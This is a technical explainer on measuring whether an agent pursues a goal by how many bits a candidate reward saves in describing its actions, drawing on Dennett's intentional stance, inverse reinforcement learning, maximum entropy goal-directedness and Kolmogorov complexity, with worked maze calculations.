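# How much a candidate reward compresses an agent's actions compared with goal-free models

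## Describing behaviour by a goal or without one

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a mouse or a chess program. An observer with a record of an agent's actions can describe them by naming a goal and saying that the agent pursues it well, or by using a model that mentions no goal, such as a table of what the agent does in each situation. The two descriptions usually differ in length. The compression gain is the number of bits saved by using the goal, and several researchers have proposed it as evidence that the agent pursues that goal.

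Suppose an agent makes 20 moves through a maze of 100 cells, each move up, down, left or right. The maze has no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two cells. Listing the moves takes two binary digits (bits) per move, such as 00 for up and 01 for down, or 40 bits in total. A reader who has the map and knows the starting cell could instead be told that the agent takes the shortest route to cell 73. Identifying one of 100 cells takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), and the reader can work out the 20 moves from the map. Describing the walk by its goal therefore saves about 33 bits, provided the reader already knows how to find a shortest route.

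*Goals and short descriptions*, an online essay on what separates agents with goals from agents without them, also uses a maze. Its reward function gives a small penalty in every cell except the exit. The function's definition stays the same when the maze grows, while a table with one move per cell needs a new entry for every new cell.

### Rewards, policies and planners

The standard model of such a setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on anything earlier. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences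 of irrational agents*, separate the reward from the rest, which they treat as a description of the world. An observer often has such a description, here a map of the maze, but no direct knowledge of the agent's goal. A candidate reward is one that the observer proposes as the agent's goal and tests against its actions.

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next action. It may depend only on the current state or on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done. A policy is optimal for a reward if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Real agents make mistakes, so most work in this area assumes near-optimal behaviour. In one common version, the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, where ε is a noise parameter.

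The planner is the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann place all of the agent's competence and biases in the planner. Different planners can produce very different behaviour from the same reward. In the maze, a greedy planner, which considers only the immediate reward, rates all moves equally until the exit is the next cell, while a planner that looks further ahead goes straight to the exit.

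Goal-free models predict an agent's actions without a planner. Behavioural cloning learns from examples which action the agent takes in each situation. An n-gram model predicts the next action from only the last few. For example, the counts in a 3-gram model might show that two moves to the left are followed by a third in 80 per cent of cases. Neither method computes which actions would achieve a goal, but behavioural cloning can be very accurate with enough examples.

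All these models describe behaviour, and the mechanism that produces it may work quite differently from the model. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares two players of noughts and crosses that play identically. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, only the searching player adapts, but a record of ordinary games has the same compression gain for both.

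### Why a better prediction is a shorter code

If a model gives an agent's next action probability p, a code built on that model can record the action in −log₂ p bits. For a reader to tell where each codeword ends without separators, a codeword of L bits must use up a share 2^−L of all the codewords available, so only a few codewords can be short. Giving each action a share equal to its probability makes its codeword −log₂ p bits long. An action with probability 1/4 therefore takes 2 bits, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. The probabilities of successive actions multiply, so their code lengths add. An action can take a fraction of a bit because an encoder can pack many actions together, and standard methods come within about two bits of the total for a whole record.

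Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the same quantity surprise and points out that language models are trained to lower their average surprise at the next piece of text. This quantity measures both how well a model predicts and how well it compresses.

With the noise parameter added to the maze example, the goal-based description gives probability 0.9 to the move along the shortest path and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three moves. If all twenty moves follow the shortest path, encoding them takes about 3 bits and naming the exit takes 6.6, for a total of 9.7. A move off the shortest path takes 4.9 bits instead of 0.15. Two such departures bring the total to about 19 bits, still less than half the length of the list. With seven, the goal-based description is longer than the list.

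### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosophical source of the idea is Daniel Dennett's work on when it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could trace the electrical events inside it (the physical stance) or follow its program step by step (the design stance), but both were already hopeless in practice for the best machines of the time. The opponent could still ask which move would be most rational, given the aims of chess and the information the computer had. Dennett called this the intentional stance and held that the decision to adopt it is pragmatic. People constantly take this stance towards animals, as when they predict that a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go towards the cheese.

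Ten years later, Dennett (1981) described the strategy step by step in *True Believers*. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given its beliefs. In the formal versions, a model of the environment represents the beliefs, a candidate reward represents the wants, and a planner predicts the action. Dennett also explained how the strategy can succeed without picking out a single action. A chess position usually allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If the goal of winning narrows 32 legal moves to six equally likely ones, recording the move takes about 2.6 bits instead of 5.

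Dennett saw that the intentional strategy also seems to work where it should not. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the attribution gives us no new predictive power, since everybody already knew that it would do nothing. This is already a comparison with a goal-free model. "It never moves" predicts the lectern perfectly, so adding a desire can only make the description longer.

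Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider how long the descriptions with and without a goal are for three more of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, and Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal, which fits into a few words, than as a mechanism, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. This comparison somewhat overstates the goal's advantage, because "it wants to win at Go" predicts particular moves only with the help of a planner that plays Go well, and only to the extent that the planner and the network choose the same moves.

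In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the link with compression explicit. He held that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, the plain record of every element, whether or not anybody can find that description. The blog Geometry Matters illustrates the point with six checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 kilobytes before compression. As the noise increases, the compressed files grow from 1 kilobyte through 19, 30, 46 and 58 to the full 65, so a pattern can be present to a degree. The bit map is a weak baseline, though, because it corresponds to the plain list of moves in the maze, and many descriptions are more efficient than that list without mentioning a goal.

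Dennett credits Robert Nozick with the objection that if Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, people might have no beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and vocal vibrations, all with the same effect on the market, and a particle-by-particle prediction does not show what they have in common. On Dennett's view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would predict is a matter of fact. As the lectern example shows, that fact still involves a comparison, and Dennett set no fixed standard for it.

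### Which reward fits, and whether any reward helps

Machine learning researchers took up goals for practical reasons. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A solution might let a machine learn a skill from an expert, or tell a biologist what an animal optimises. Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for learning the reward instead of imitating the policy: a reward carries over to new environments, people can interpret it, and it allows the learner to outperform its teacher. They also make the compression claim in passing, saying that the reward is usually a much more succinct description of the task than the policy is.

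Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many rewards make the same policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, these always include the reward that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

Inverse reinforcement learning in this form assumes that there is a reward to find, and Orseau and colleagues object that it does not tell us whether to treat a system as an agent. Their method compares goal-based and goal-free explanations. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in 2024, instead measures how well the hypothesis that a system optimises a given utility function predicts its decisions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective; in their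 view, it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Code length partly settles that question, because a more detailed goal takes more bits to state and offsets them only if the detail improves the predictions. If two goals predict the same moves, the record cannot be used to choose between them, and their relative length depends on the language the observer uses to state them.

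### A reward for any policy

A reward can be constructed to fit any deterministic policy, however pointless, which is a worse problem than having several plausible rewards to choose from. Armstrong and Mindermann do this by assigning a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action. With this reward, even the greedy planner returns exactly the original policy. A planner that looks ahead also returns it if the number of steps is fixed, because each departure loses a point that no later step can make up. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and notes that its twitching maximises some utility function.

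Shah used this fact against the argument that advanced AI must pursue goals because it will maximise some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his reasoning as technically sound: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result for an observer who may choose the environment as well as the goal: a policy is uniquely optimal for some such pair exactly when it is deterministic. Testing for unique optimality therefore separates deterministic policies from random ones, but McGregor and colleagues doubt that it can separate agents from non-agents.

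A perfect fit therefore proves nothing, and the reward's own length has to count. In the maze, a reward for following the policy must specify the approved move in each cell. That takes 200 bits for the whole maze, or 40 if it covers only the 20 cells where the figure made a move, the same as listing the moves directly. A reward that is zero everywhere takes almost no bits to state, but it makes all four moves equally good, so each move still takes 2 bits and the total is again about 40. To save bits, a reward must be short and also predict the moves, as the exit reward does.

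*Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* builds the same requirement into a ratio of two probabilities. One is the probability of drawing a policy directly from all policies, and the other is the probability of reaching it by first drawing a reward, with simple rewards more likely to be drawn. Because a code length is minus the logarithm of a probability, the logarithm of this ratio is a difference in code length, measured in bits.

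The length of a goal-based description includes the planner as well as the goal. In the discussion under *Goals and short descriptions*, a commenter imagines a chess program in which 100 bytes of code recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes train the player, and the finished network takes up a billion bytes. If computing time is ignored, as it is in Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the data), 50,000 bytes is the better measure of the player's complexity, because the training code fully describes the network. The 100 bytes are a sufficient description only for someone who already has the rest of the program.

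The saving also depends on the goal-free description used for comparison. The list of moves in the maze was a weak baseline, because it used 2 bits per move even where walls left the figure no choice. Suppose the figure started in a dead end and passed five forks, each with two ways onward. A goal-free rule that never turns back, never walks into a wall and guesses evenly at forks records the whole walk in 5 bits. The goal takes 6.6 bits, so it is now the longer description, although it saved 33 bits against the list. Ten such walks from different dead ends to the same exit would take 50 bits under the rule, while the goal would still need to be stated only once. Anyone who reports that a goal shortens the description of an agent's behaviour therefore has to say which goal-free description it was compared with.

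## Turning a reward into a code for actions

Imagine a sender and a reader who both have the map of a maze with 64 open cells. Both know where several runs started and how many moves each run took, but only the sender has seen the moves, 100 in total. Listing them at 2 bits each takes 200 bits. The sender suspects that all the runs were heading for one exit. From every cell, exactly one move lies on a shortest route to this exit, and the agent chose that move 90 times out of 100.

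The sender can name the exit, let the reader work out the best move in each cell, and then record only how the agent departed from those moves. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the general form, a two-part code. The first part states a model, and the second records the data for a reader who has that model. The sender picks the model that gives the fewest bits in total. In a reward-based code, the model is a candidate reward and a noise parameter.

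### Stating the reward

If the sender and receiver agree that any of the 64 cells could be the exit, naming one takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. They have to agree before the sender sees the moves because, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out, anyone who has already seen a sequence can design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for it.

Most rewards are more complex than the name of a single cell. A function that gives each of the 64 cells its own value, at 8 bits of precision, takes 512 bits to state, more than twice the length of the plain list of moves. The sender can shorten the description of simple rewards by reserving short codewords for them, which amounts to choosing a prior, a probability for each reward before seeing any data. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), which represents a reward as a small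 machine that changes state as the agent acts, started with a uniform prior but found it useful to favour simple machines. Its prior gives each transition a fixed probability of carrying no reward and splits the remaining probability equally among the other possible rewards. A similar prior for the maze might give each cell a 1/64 chance of containing a reward of a fixed size. Stating a single exit then takes 7.4 bits, and each further rewarded cell adds about 6.

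Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose a prior over rewards to suit the type of problem. In a planning task, they expect low rewards in most states and high rewards in a few, so they use a distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. The compression gain therefore depends partly on what the observer expects before the agent acts.

### From the exit to the best moves

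The planner now computes an action value, Q(s, a), for every cell and move. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models how people guess the goal of a figure moving through a maze. It assigns a reward of −1 to each straight step and −√2 to each diagonal step until the figure reaches its goal. With a reward of −1 per step in the 64-cell maze, the value of a move is minus the number of steps to the exit, counting that move. The planner can find all these distances by working outwards from the exit, and the optimal move in each cell is the one with the highest value.

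The reader can repeat this computation, so the message doesn't need to include the table of best moves. A code that allowed only optimal moves could not encode a mistake, because it would give that move probability zero, and −log₂ 0 is infinite. The noise model prevents this by giving every possible move a nonzero probability.

### Departures at a constant rate

The epsilon-greedy model, already used for the smaller record of 20 moves, assumes that the agent departs from optimal actions at a constant rate ε. If m of the A available actions are optimal, each of these has probability (1 − ε)/m, and each of the others has probability ε/(A − m). In reinforcement learning, ε is usually the chance of drawing from all the actions, including the best one. Orseau and colleagues change this definition slightly, which makes the probability of a whole record easy to average over ε.

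With one optimal move out of four, the 100 moves in the maze have probability

(1 − ε)^90 × (ε/3)^10.

This is highest at ε = 0.1, the observed rate of departures, where the record takes 62.7 bits. However, the sender learned that rate from the moves, and the reader doesn't know it yet.

Orseau and colleagues solve this by averaging over all values of ε between 0 and 1, with equal weight on each. For T actions, K of them optimal, the average of (1 − ε)^K × ε^(T − K) is the integral

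∫ (1 − ε)^K ε^(T − K) dε = K! (T − K)! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, K)],

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose which K of the T actions are optimal. The result also follows without calculus. Draw ε and T further numbers at random between 0 and 1, and call an action optimal if its number is larger than ε. Since ε is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 numbers, K is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. Each count therefore has probability 1/(T + 1), which the C(T, K) arrangements with that count share equally.

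Multiplying by 1/m for each optimal action and by 1/(A − m) for each departure gives the full closed form. In the maze, m is always 1, so optimal moves need no more bits, and each departure needs log₂ 3 more bits to specify which of the other three moves the agent made.

| Part of the reward-based code | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of the 64 cells is the exit | 6.0 |
| How many of the 100 moves were optimal | 6.7 |
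| Which moves were the 10 departures | 44.0 |
| Which other move the agent made each time | 15.8 |
| Total | 72.5 |

The actions take 66.5 bits and the whole code takes 72.5 bits, so the compression gain over the uniform code is 127.5 bits. The gain would be smaller against a better goal-free model.

Not knowing ε adds 3.7 bits to the 62.7. The sender could instead state ε as one of 101 values from 0 to 1, but that takes 6.7 bits and brings the action part to 69.4. A list of ten values that happened to include 0.1 would bring it to 66.1. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* mentions the difficulty that two-part codes require someone to choose the precision of the parameters, which affects the result. Averaging avoids that choice. It gives the same length as encoding the moves one at a time and, after K optimal moves out of T, assigning probability (K + 1)/(T + 2) to the next move being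 optimal. The receiver can update that probability too.

When the rate is unknown, the extra code length grows only slowly with the length of the record. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) uses a slightly different average for sequences of two symbols, with more weight on rates near 0 and 1. For n symbols, it needs at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best fixed rate, or 4.3 bits for 100 symbols. The equal weighting needs 6.7 extra bits in its worst case, when all 100 moves are optimal or none are.

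With the exit included, the reward-based code is shorter than the list once 42 of the 100 moves are optimal. An agent moving at random would make about 25 optimal moves, and the code would then take 209.2 bits, 9.2 more than the list. With fewer optimal moves than that, the code gets shorter again. For an agent that never makes the optimal move, it takes 171.2 bits, 28.8 fewer than the list, because ruling out one move in every cell also narrows down the agent's actions. To count only pursuit of the exit, and not avoidance of it, an observer has to restrict ε to values below 3/4, the rate at which a random agent departs from the optimal move.

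The model also assumes that departures are equally likely everywhere. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that when language models moved through grids, their share of optimal actions, K/T, fell linearly with distance from the goal for distances below 20 steps. If one of the ten departures in the maze came in the 50 moves closest to the exit and the other nine in the remaining 50, using a separate rate for each half would save up to 5.8 bits, minus the bits needed to encode the second rate.

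### When several actions are equally good

In an open room with the exit up and to the right, both up and right are optimal, so the code needs another bit each time to specify which one the agent takes. Suppose two of the four moves were optimal in every cell of the example and the agent still made 90 optimal moves. Those moves would take 90 extra bits, while each of the 10 departures would take 1 bit to identify instead of 1.58. The total with the exit would be 156.6 bits, and the gain would drop from 127.5 to 43.4 bits. Making 90 optimal moves out of 100 would also be less impressive, because half of all random moves would be optimal.

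The extreme case is a reward that makes every action optimal. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) notes that an optimal agent could then choose at random or repeat one action forever. Among policies that fit equally well, the principle of maximum causal entropy selects the most random one, given what the agent knows at each step, so tied actions get equal probabilities. For the reward that is zero everywhere, the closed form gives 206.7 bits for any 100 moves, 6.7 more than the plain list, because it still reserves probability for suboptimal moves when there are none.

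Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name two changes to a reward that never affect the optimal policy. One is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The other is potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state, so the additions largely cancel along a route. Since the epsilon-greedy code uses only the set of best actions, rewards that differ only in these ways give the actions the same code length. The sender can therefore choose whichever reward is shortest to state.

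### Departures that depend on what they cost

In the epsilon-greedy model a small mistake is as unlikely as a disastrous one. The soft-optimal model instead makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. Ramachandran and Amir, who call this number α, use it to express how confident the observer is that the agent can choose well.

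In a corridor cell, going forward is best, walking into either side wall wastes one step, and going back wastes two. With β = 2, the probabilities are 0.776 for forward, 0.105 for each wall and 0.014 for back. Encoding a forward move therefore takes 0.4 bits, a move into a wall 3.3 and a move back 6.1. An epsilon-greedy agent with the same chance of going forward would need 3.7 bits for any of the three mistakes. The soft-optimal code is therefore shorter than the epsilon-greedy code for agents whose mistakes are mostly small, and longer for agents that make every mistake equally often, however bad it is. If all mistakes are equally bad in every cell, the two noise models give the same probabilities.

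Ramachandran and Amir compute Q on the assumption that the agent will act optimally from the next step onwards, although they expect it to make mistakes. The method that Gleave and Toyer describe, and that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt for MEG, carries the noise into the future as well. Instead of the highest value available in the next state s′, the planner uses a soft maximum:

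Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))].

The planner works backwards from the last step, where Q is the immediate reward. As β goes to infinity, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum. The soft-optimal policy is the most random of all policies with the same expected reward, so using it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond that expected reward.

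MacDermott and colleagues fit β by comparing the agent's average utility with that of the soft-optimal policy at the current β. The first minus the second is the slope of the expected log-probability with respect to β, so β should go up if the agent does better than the policy and down if it does worse. The expected log-probability is concave in β, so it has no local peaks to get stuck on, and small steps in the right direction lead to the best value. At that value, the two averages are equal. For a perfect agent, the best β is infinite, and the fit approaches its limit without reaching it.

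Fitting β matters because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Suppose a mouse always goes towards the cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. If β stays at 1, the right direction has probability 0.88 and takes 0.18 bits to encode. Doubling the utilities raises the probability to 0.98 and reduces the code length to 0.03 bits, although the preference is the same. Fitting β removes this effect. If we multiply the equation for Q by β, the reward appears only in the product β × r, so doubling r and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is 0.69 with utilities of 1 and −1 and half that with 2 and −2, and the code length is the same for both.

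Like ε, a fitted β should add to the length of the message. Averaging over β generally has no closed form, because the planner has to recompute Q for each value. An observer would therefore normally fix a list of values in advance and either specify one in the message or average over them. MEG uses the best β without counting it in the message length. It also allows negative values, so an agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably gets it. To separate the two, MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random.

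Gleave and Toyer show that fitting a reward under this noise model is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, which minimises the second part of the code. With a discount factor γ below 1, their likelihood raises the probability of the action at time t to the power γ^t. The resulting numbers no longer add up to 1 over all possible records, so they do not correspond to a code. An observer measuring compression can discount rewards inside the planner but must count every action's bits in full.

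### What comes free

The 72.5 bits don't include the map. If the 64 cells form an 8 by 8 square, a wall could separate any of 112 pairs of neighbours, so describing the walls takes up to 112 bits. The uniform code doesn't need a map, so if the reader had to receive one to decode the reward-based message, the gain would drop from 127.5 bits to 15.5. Further runs would recover these bits, since each additional move saves about 1.4 bits at the same accuracy and the map has to be sent only once. It seems reasonable to leave the map out when the observer already has it, but the full gain then applies only to that observer.

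Neither code has to include chance events in the environment, such as wind that pushes the agent sideways. Gleave and Toyer split the log-probability of a complete history into terms for the actions and terms for the environment, and the environment terms are the same for every reward. Both codes can therefore take the observed states as given. Planning still requires the probability of wind, however, which must be known or estimated. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the ability to run different policies in the environment and cannot work from recorded behaviour alone.

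*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) lists the inputs that different planners need. The ordinary planner for a Markov decision process takes a reward, a discount factor and a transition function, and another planner also takes a reference policy and a weight for staying close to it. Adjusting any of these inputs can improve the fit. If the observer adjusts the discount factor until the planner's moves match the agent's, the message must include the discount factor's value, just as it includes ε.

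The planner is the largest item left out of the bit count. Even a 100-byte shortest-path program would add 800 bits, turning the gain in the maze into a loss of 672. Observers usually treat the planner as shared knowledge, just as the sender and reader of a compressed file already have the decompression program. Orseau and colleagues warn that this omission might make everything look like an agent under the speed prior, which gives less probability to programs that take longer to run. The prior penalizes a goal-free program for its computing time, but the time needed to solve the agent's Bellman equation, which defines the value of each action by the values of those that follow, is not counted. They suggest doubling the number of bits counted for the reward. In the maze, the exit would then take 12 bits and the gain would be 121.5. This correction is rough because the amount of computation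 a reward requires has little to do with how many bits it takes to state.

### Searching through many rewards

An observer usually considers more than one exit, and the more rewards the observer tries, the better the best one will fit, even if the agent has no goal. The tutorial on minimum description length states that a code fixed in advance has at most about a 2^−k chance of shortening a random sequence by more than k bits, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits. With 64 candidate exits, the limit for the best one rises to 64 × 2^−k, or 2^−(k − 6). Counting the 6 bits needed to name the exit exactly offsets this increase. Naming one of a million candidates takes 20 bits, and naming one of the ways to mark each of the 64 cells as good or neutral takes 64.

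The sender can encode the record using all the goals at once instead of choosing one. Orseau and colleagues give each goal a weight and add up the weighted probabilities of the record under each goal. Veness and colleagues show that the code from any such mixture is at most −log₂ w bits longer than the code for its best member, where w is that member's weight. With equal weights on the 64 exits, the mixture takes at most 72.5 bits, and slightly fewer if other exits also predict some of the moves.

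MEG also leaves out the bits needed to specify the utility function. When that function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best result over a class of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. To avoid a trivial fit that assigns high utility to whatever the agent does, they let utility depend on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, and not on its actions. They mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. A restriction of this kind excludes the worst cases, but the advantage from searching still grows with the class, so a score that leaves out these bits is not a compression gain.

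### When the goal changes

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards one destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand. A planner with a single fixed goal can explain the turn only as noise. Their second model allows the goal to change after each action with a constant probability, and a value of 0.25 best matched people's judgements of short animated paths in the first experiment. That rate adds many bits to the code for a long record, because each action after which the goal stays the same takes 0.42 bits, or 41 bits over 100 actions with no change.

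The switching prior, which Orseau and colleagues borrowed from Veness and colleagues, makes a change of goal less likely as the record gets longer. In the original version, the goal changes just before action t with probability 1/t. The probability that it never changes during 100 actions is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 99/100 = 1/100, so it takes 6.6 bits to encode that the goal stays the same. A single change just before move 51 of the maze record, to one of the 63 other exits, adds another 11.6 bits, 6.0 for the new exit and 5.6 for the timing. With M goals, n actions and s changes, the prior adds at most (s + 1)(log₂ M + log₂ n) bits to the code length. Orseau and colleagues found that the prior did not combine well with the closed form over ε, so they averaged over 50 fixed values of ε instead.

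At ε = 0.1, turning a departure into an optimal move saves 4.8 bits, so a change of goal in the middle of the record shortens the code only if it accounts for at least three departures. If changing goals took no extra bits, any route would look purposeful, since every step to a neighbouring cell is optimal for an agent that wants to be in that cell. Around the middle of the record, changing goals every five moves would take more bits than the 10 needed to list each five moves directly.

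## What an ideal compressor leaves for the goal to save

In the 64-cell maze, the reward gained 127.5 bits over a plain list of moves. The gain is smaller over a better baseline, and the best conceivable baseline is a compressor that always finds the shortest description of its data. No reward can gain more than a fixed number of bits over this ideal compressor, however long the agent acts and however well it pursues its goal.

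### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost always need a program of about a million bits. The complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that takes the history so far and returns the next action.

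Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because the same interpreter can be placed in front of every program to run it in the new language. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this constant can be arbitrarily large, since a contrived language could encode any chosen object as a single 0. No program can compute K for every input, so practical compressors and cloning models can only approach it from above.

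### Naming the goal is already a description

Suppose a policy π is optimal for a utility function U and a prior ζ. The utility function scores whole histories, for example by their total reward, and the prior gives the agent's probabilities for how the environment will respond. Take the shortest program for U and the shortest program for ζ, and put in front of them a planner that reads both and works out the best action. The result is a program for π. A shorter one may exist, so

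K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c,

where c is the length of the planner, which is the same for every goal and every prior. Rearranging gives K(π) − K(U) − K(ζ) ≤ c. The left side is what an observer saves by stating the goal and the agent's beliefs instead of the shortest description of the policy. It can never exceed c.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves a version of this for deterministic environments and a fixed number of steps t. The proof describes a program that simulates the environment, tries every sequence of t actions and keeps those with the highest reward. The program needs a description of the environment and its rewards, the number t, and a search routine of fixed length. The simplest optimal sequence therefore has complexity at most K(environment) + K(t) plus a constant, as does the simplest optimal policy.

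There is no matching limit on how many bits naming the goal can lose if the observer also has to encode the environment. Hernández-Orallo imagines an environment that shows the agent incompressible data and rewards it for repeating what it sees. Describing this environment takes a great many bits, but the best policy is just to copy, which takes few bits to describe.

In the maze, both codes are given the map, so only the exit and the planner matter. With a planner of 100 bytes, c is 800 bits. An agent that makes the best move 90 per cent of the time saves about 1.4 bits per move against the plain list, so its gain over the list passes 800 bits after roughly 600 moves and keeps growing. An ideal compressor would have stopped listing moves long before that. It could store the best move for each of the 64 cells in 128 bits, then record the departures exactly as the reward-based code does. Naming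 the exit in 6 bits saves 122 bits against this table, however many moves the agent makes. The table would be longer than the planner only in a maze of more than about 400 cells.

The ideal compressor may also use a goal, because the shortest program for an agent's moves may contain a planner and a reward. Forbidding this would require a clear line between programs that plan and programs that don't. It is hard to see where to draw one, because anyone with unlimited time and storage can run a search in advance for every situation and replace it with a table of the results.

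### The reward for following the policy

Rewarding the agent for doing whatever π does gives a lower bound. A program for this reward consists of the program for π and a few lines that compare the agent's action with π's, so its complexity is at most K(π) + c′, where c′ is the length of those few lines (and of the greedy planner, if the observer counts it). For every deterministic policy, therefore, some reward does at most c′ bits worse than the ideal compressor, and no reward does more than c bits better.

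The best gain thus always lies between −c′ and c, whether or not the agent has a goal. Suppose someone fills in the table of 64 moves by tossing coins. The table's shortest description takes about 128 bits, and the reward for following the table takes about as many, so the gain is close to zero. An agent that heads for the exit and an agent that always moves left both have much shorter descriptions.

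A large gain therefore always reflects some limit on the baseline. The baseline may belong to a class of models that can't express the behaviour, like an n-gram model with no access to the map. It may have too little data, like a cloning model with no examples from half of the cells. Or it may lack the computing time for the search that an ideal compressor would run. In each case, the gain measures what the reward and planner supply that the baseline lacks.

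### The same limit for recorded actions

An observer usually has only a record of some actions, not the whole policy. Orseau and colleagues call a system without goals a device, and their ideal baseline is a mixture of all computable devices. Each device is a program that returns a probability for the next action, and a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ. The mixture encodes a record of any length with at most ℓ more bits than an ℓ-bit program would need on its own.

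This mixture contains an interpreter for agents. One of the devices consists of a planner followed by a utility function, and it gives exactly the same probabilities as the reward-based code. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description.

A constant of this kind can still determine whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two and update them by Bayes' rule. Each bit of difference in code length doubles or halves the odds, so a 10-bit advantage gives a probability of 99.9 per cent. Rewriting the interpreter in another language could easily change its length by more than 10 bits, so a probability of nearly 1 may depend more on the language than on the system.

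### Charging for computing time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. The earlier chess program has 100 bytes of reward, 50,000 bytes of training code and a billion-byte network, so an ideal compressor uses the training code, even if running it takes a year.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time. Kt, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. KT adds the running time itself. Suppose the training program runs for a year at 10^15 operations per second and the finished network needs 10^11 operations per move.

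| Description of the chess player | Length in bits | Operations | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished network | 8 billion | 10^11 | 8 billion | about 10^11 |
| Training program | 400,000 | 3 × 10^22 | 400,075 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Reward with a free planner | 800 | not counted | 800 | 800 |

Under Kt, a year of training adds only 75 bits, so the training program still gives a much lower baseline than the network. Under KT, the network gives the lower baseline. The reward gives a lower total than either baseline under both measures, though a description based on the reward would also have to include every move on which the network differs from the planner.

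The reward-based code wins because its planner's length and running time aren't counted. Exhaustive search through 10^120 possible games, Claude Shannon's rough estimate for chess, would add about 400 bits under Kt and 10^120 under KT. An observer could use the training program as the planner, but the reward-based code would then take as many bits as the training program. Once the planner's length and running time both count, the reward-based code is one more program, and its total can't be below the minimum over all programs. It can beat an ideal baseline with limited time only if the baseline's computation is counted and the planner's isn't. Hernández-Orallo makes the corresponding point about the proof, that the upper limit need not hold for a measure such as Kt, because knowing the rules of chess and the opponent's moves doesn't make the quickest win easy to compute.

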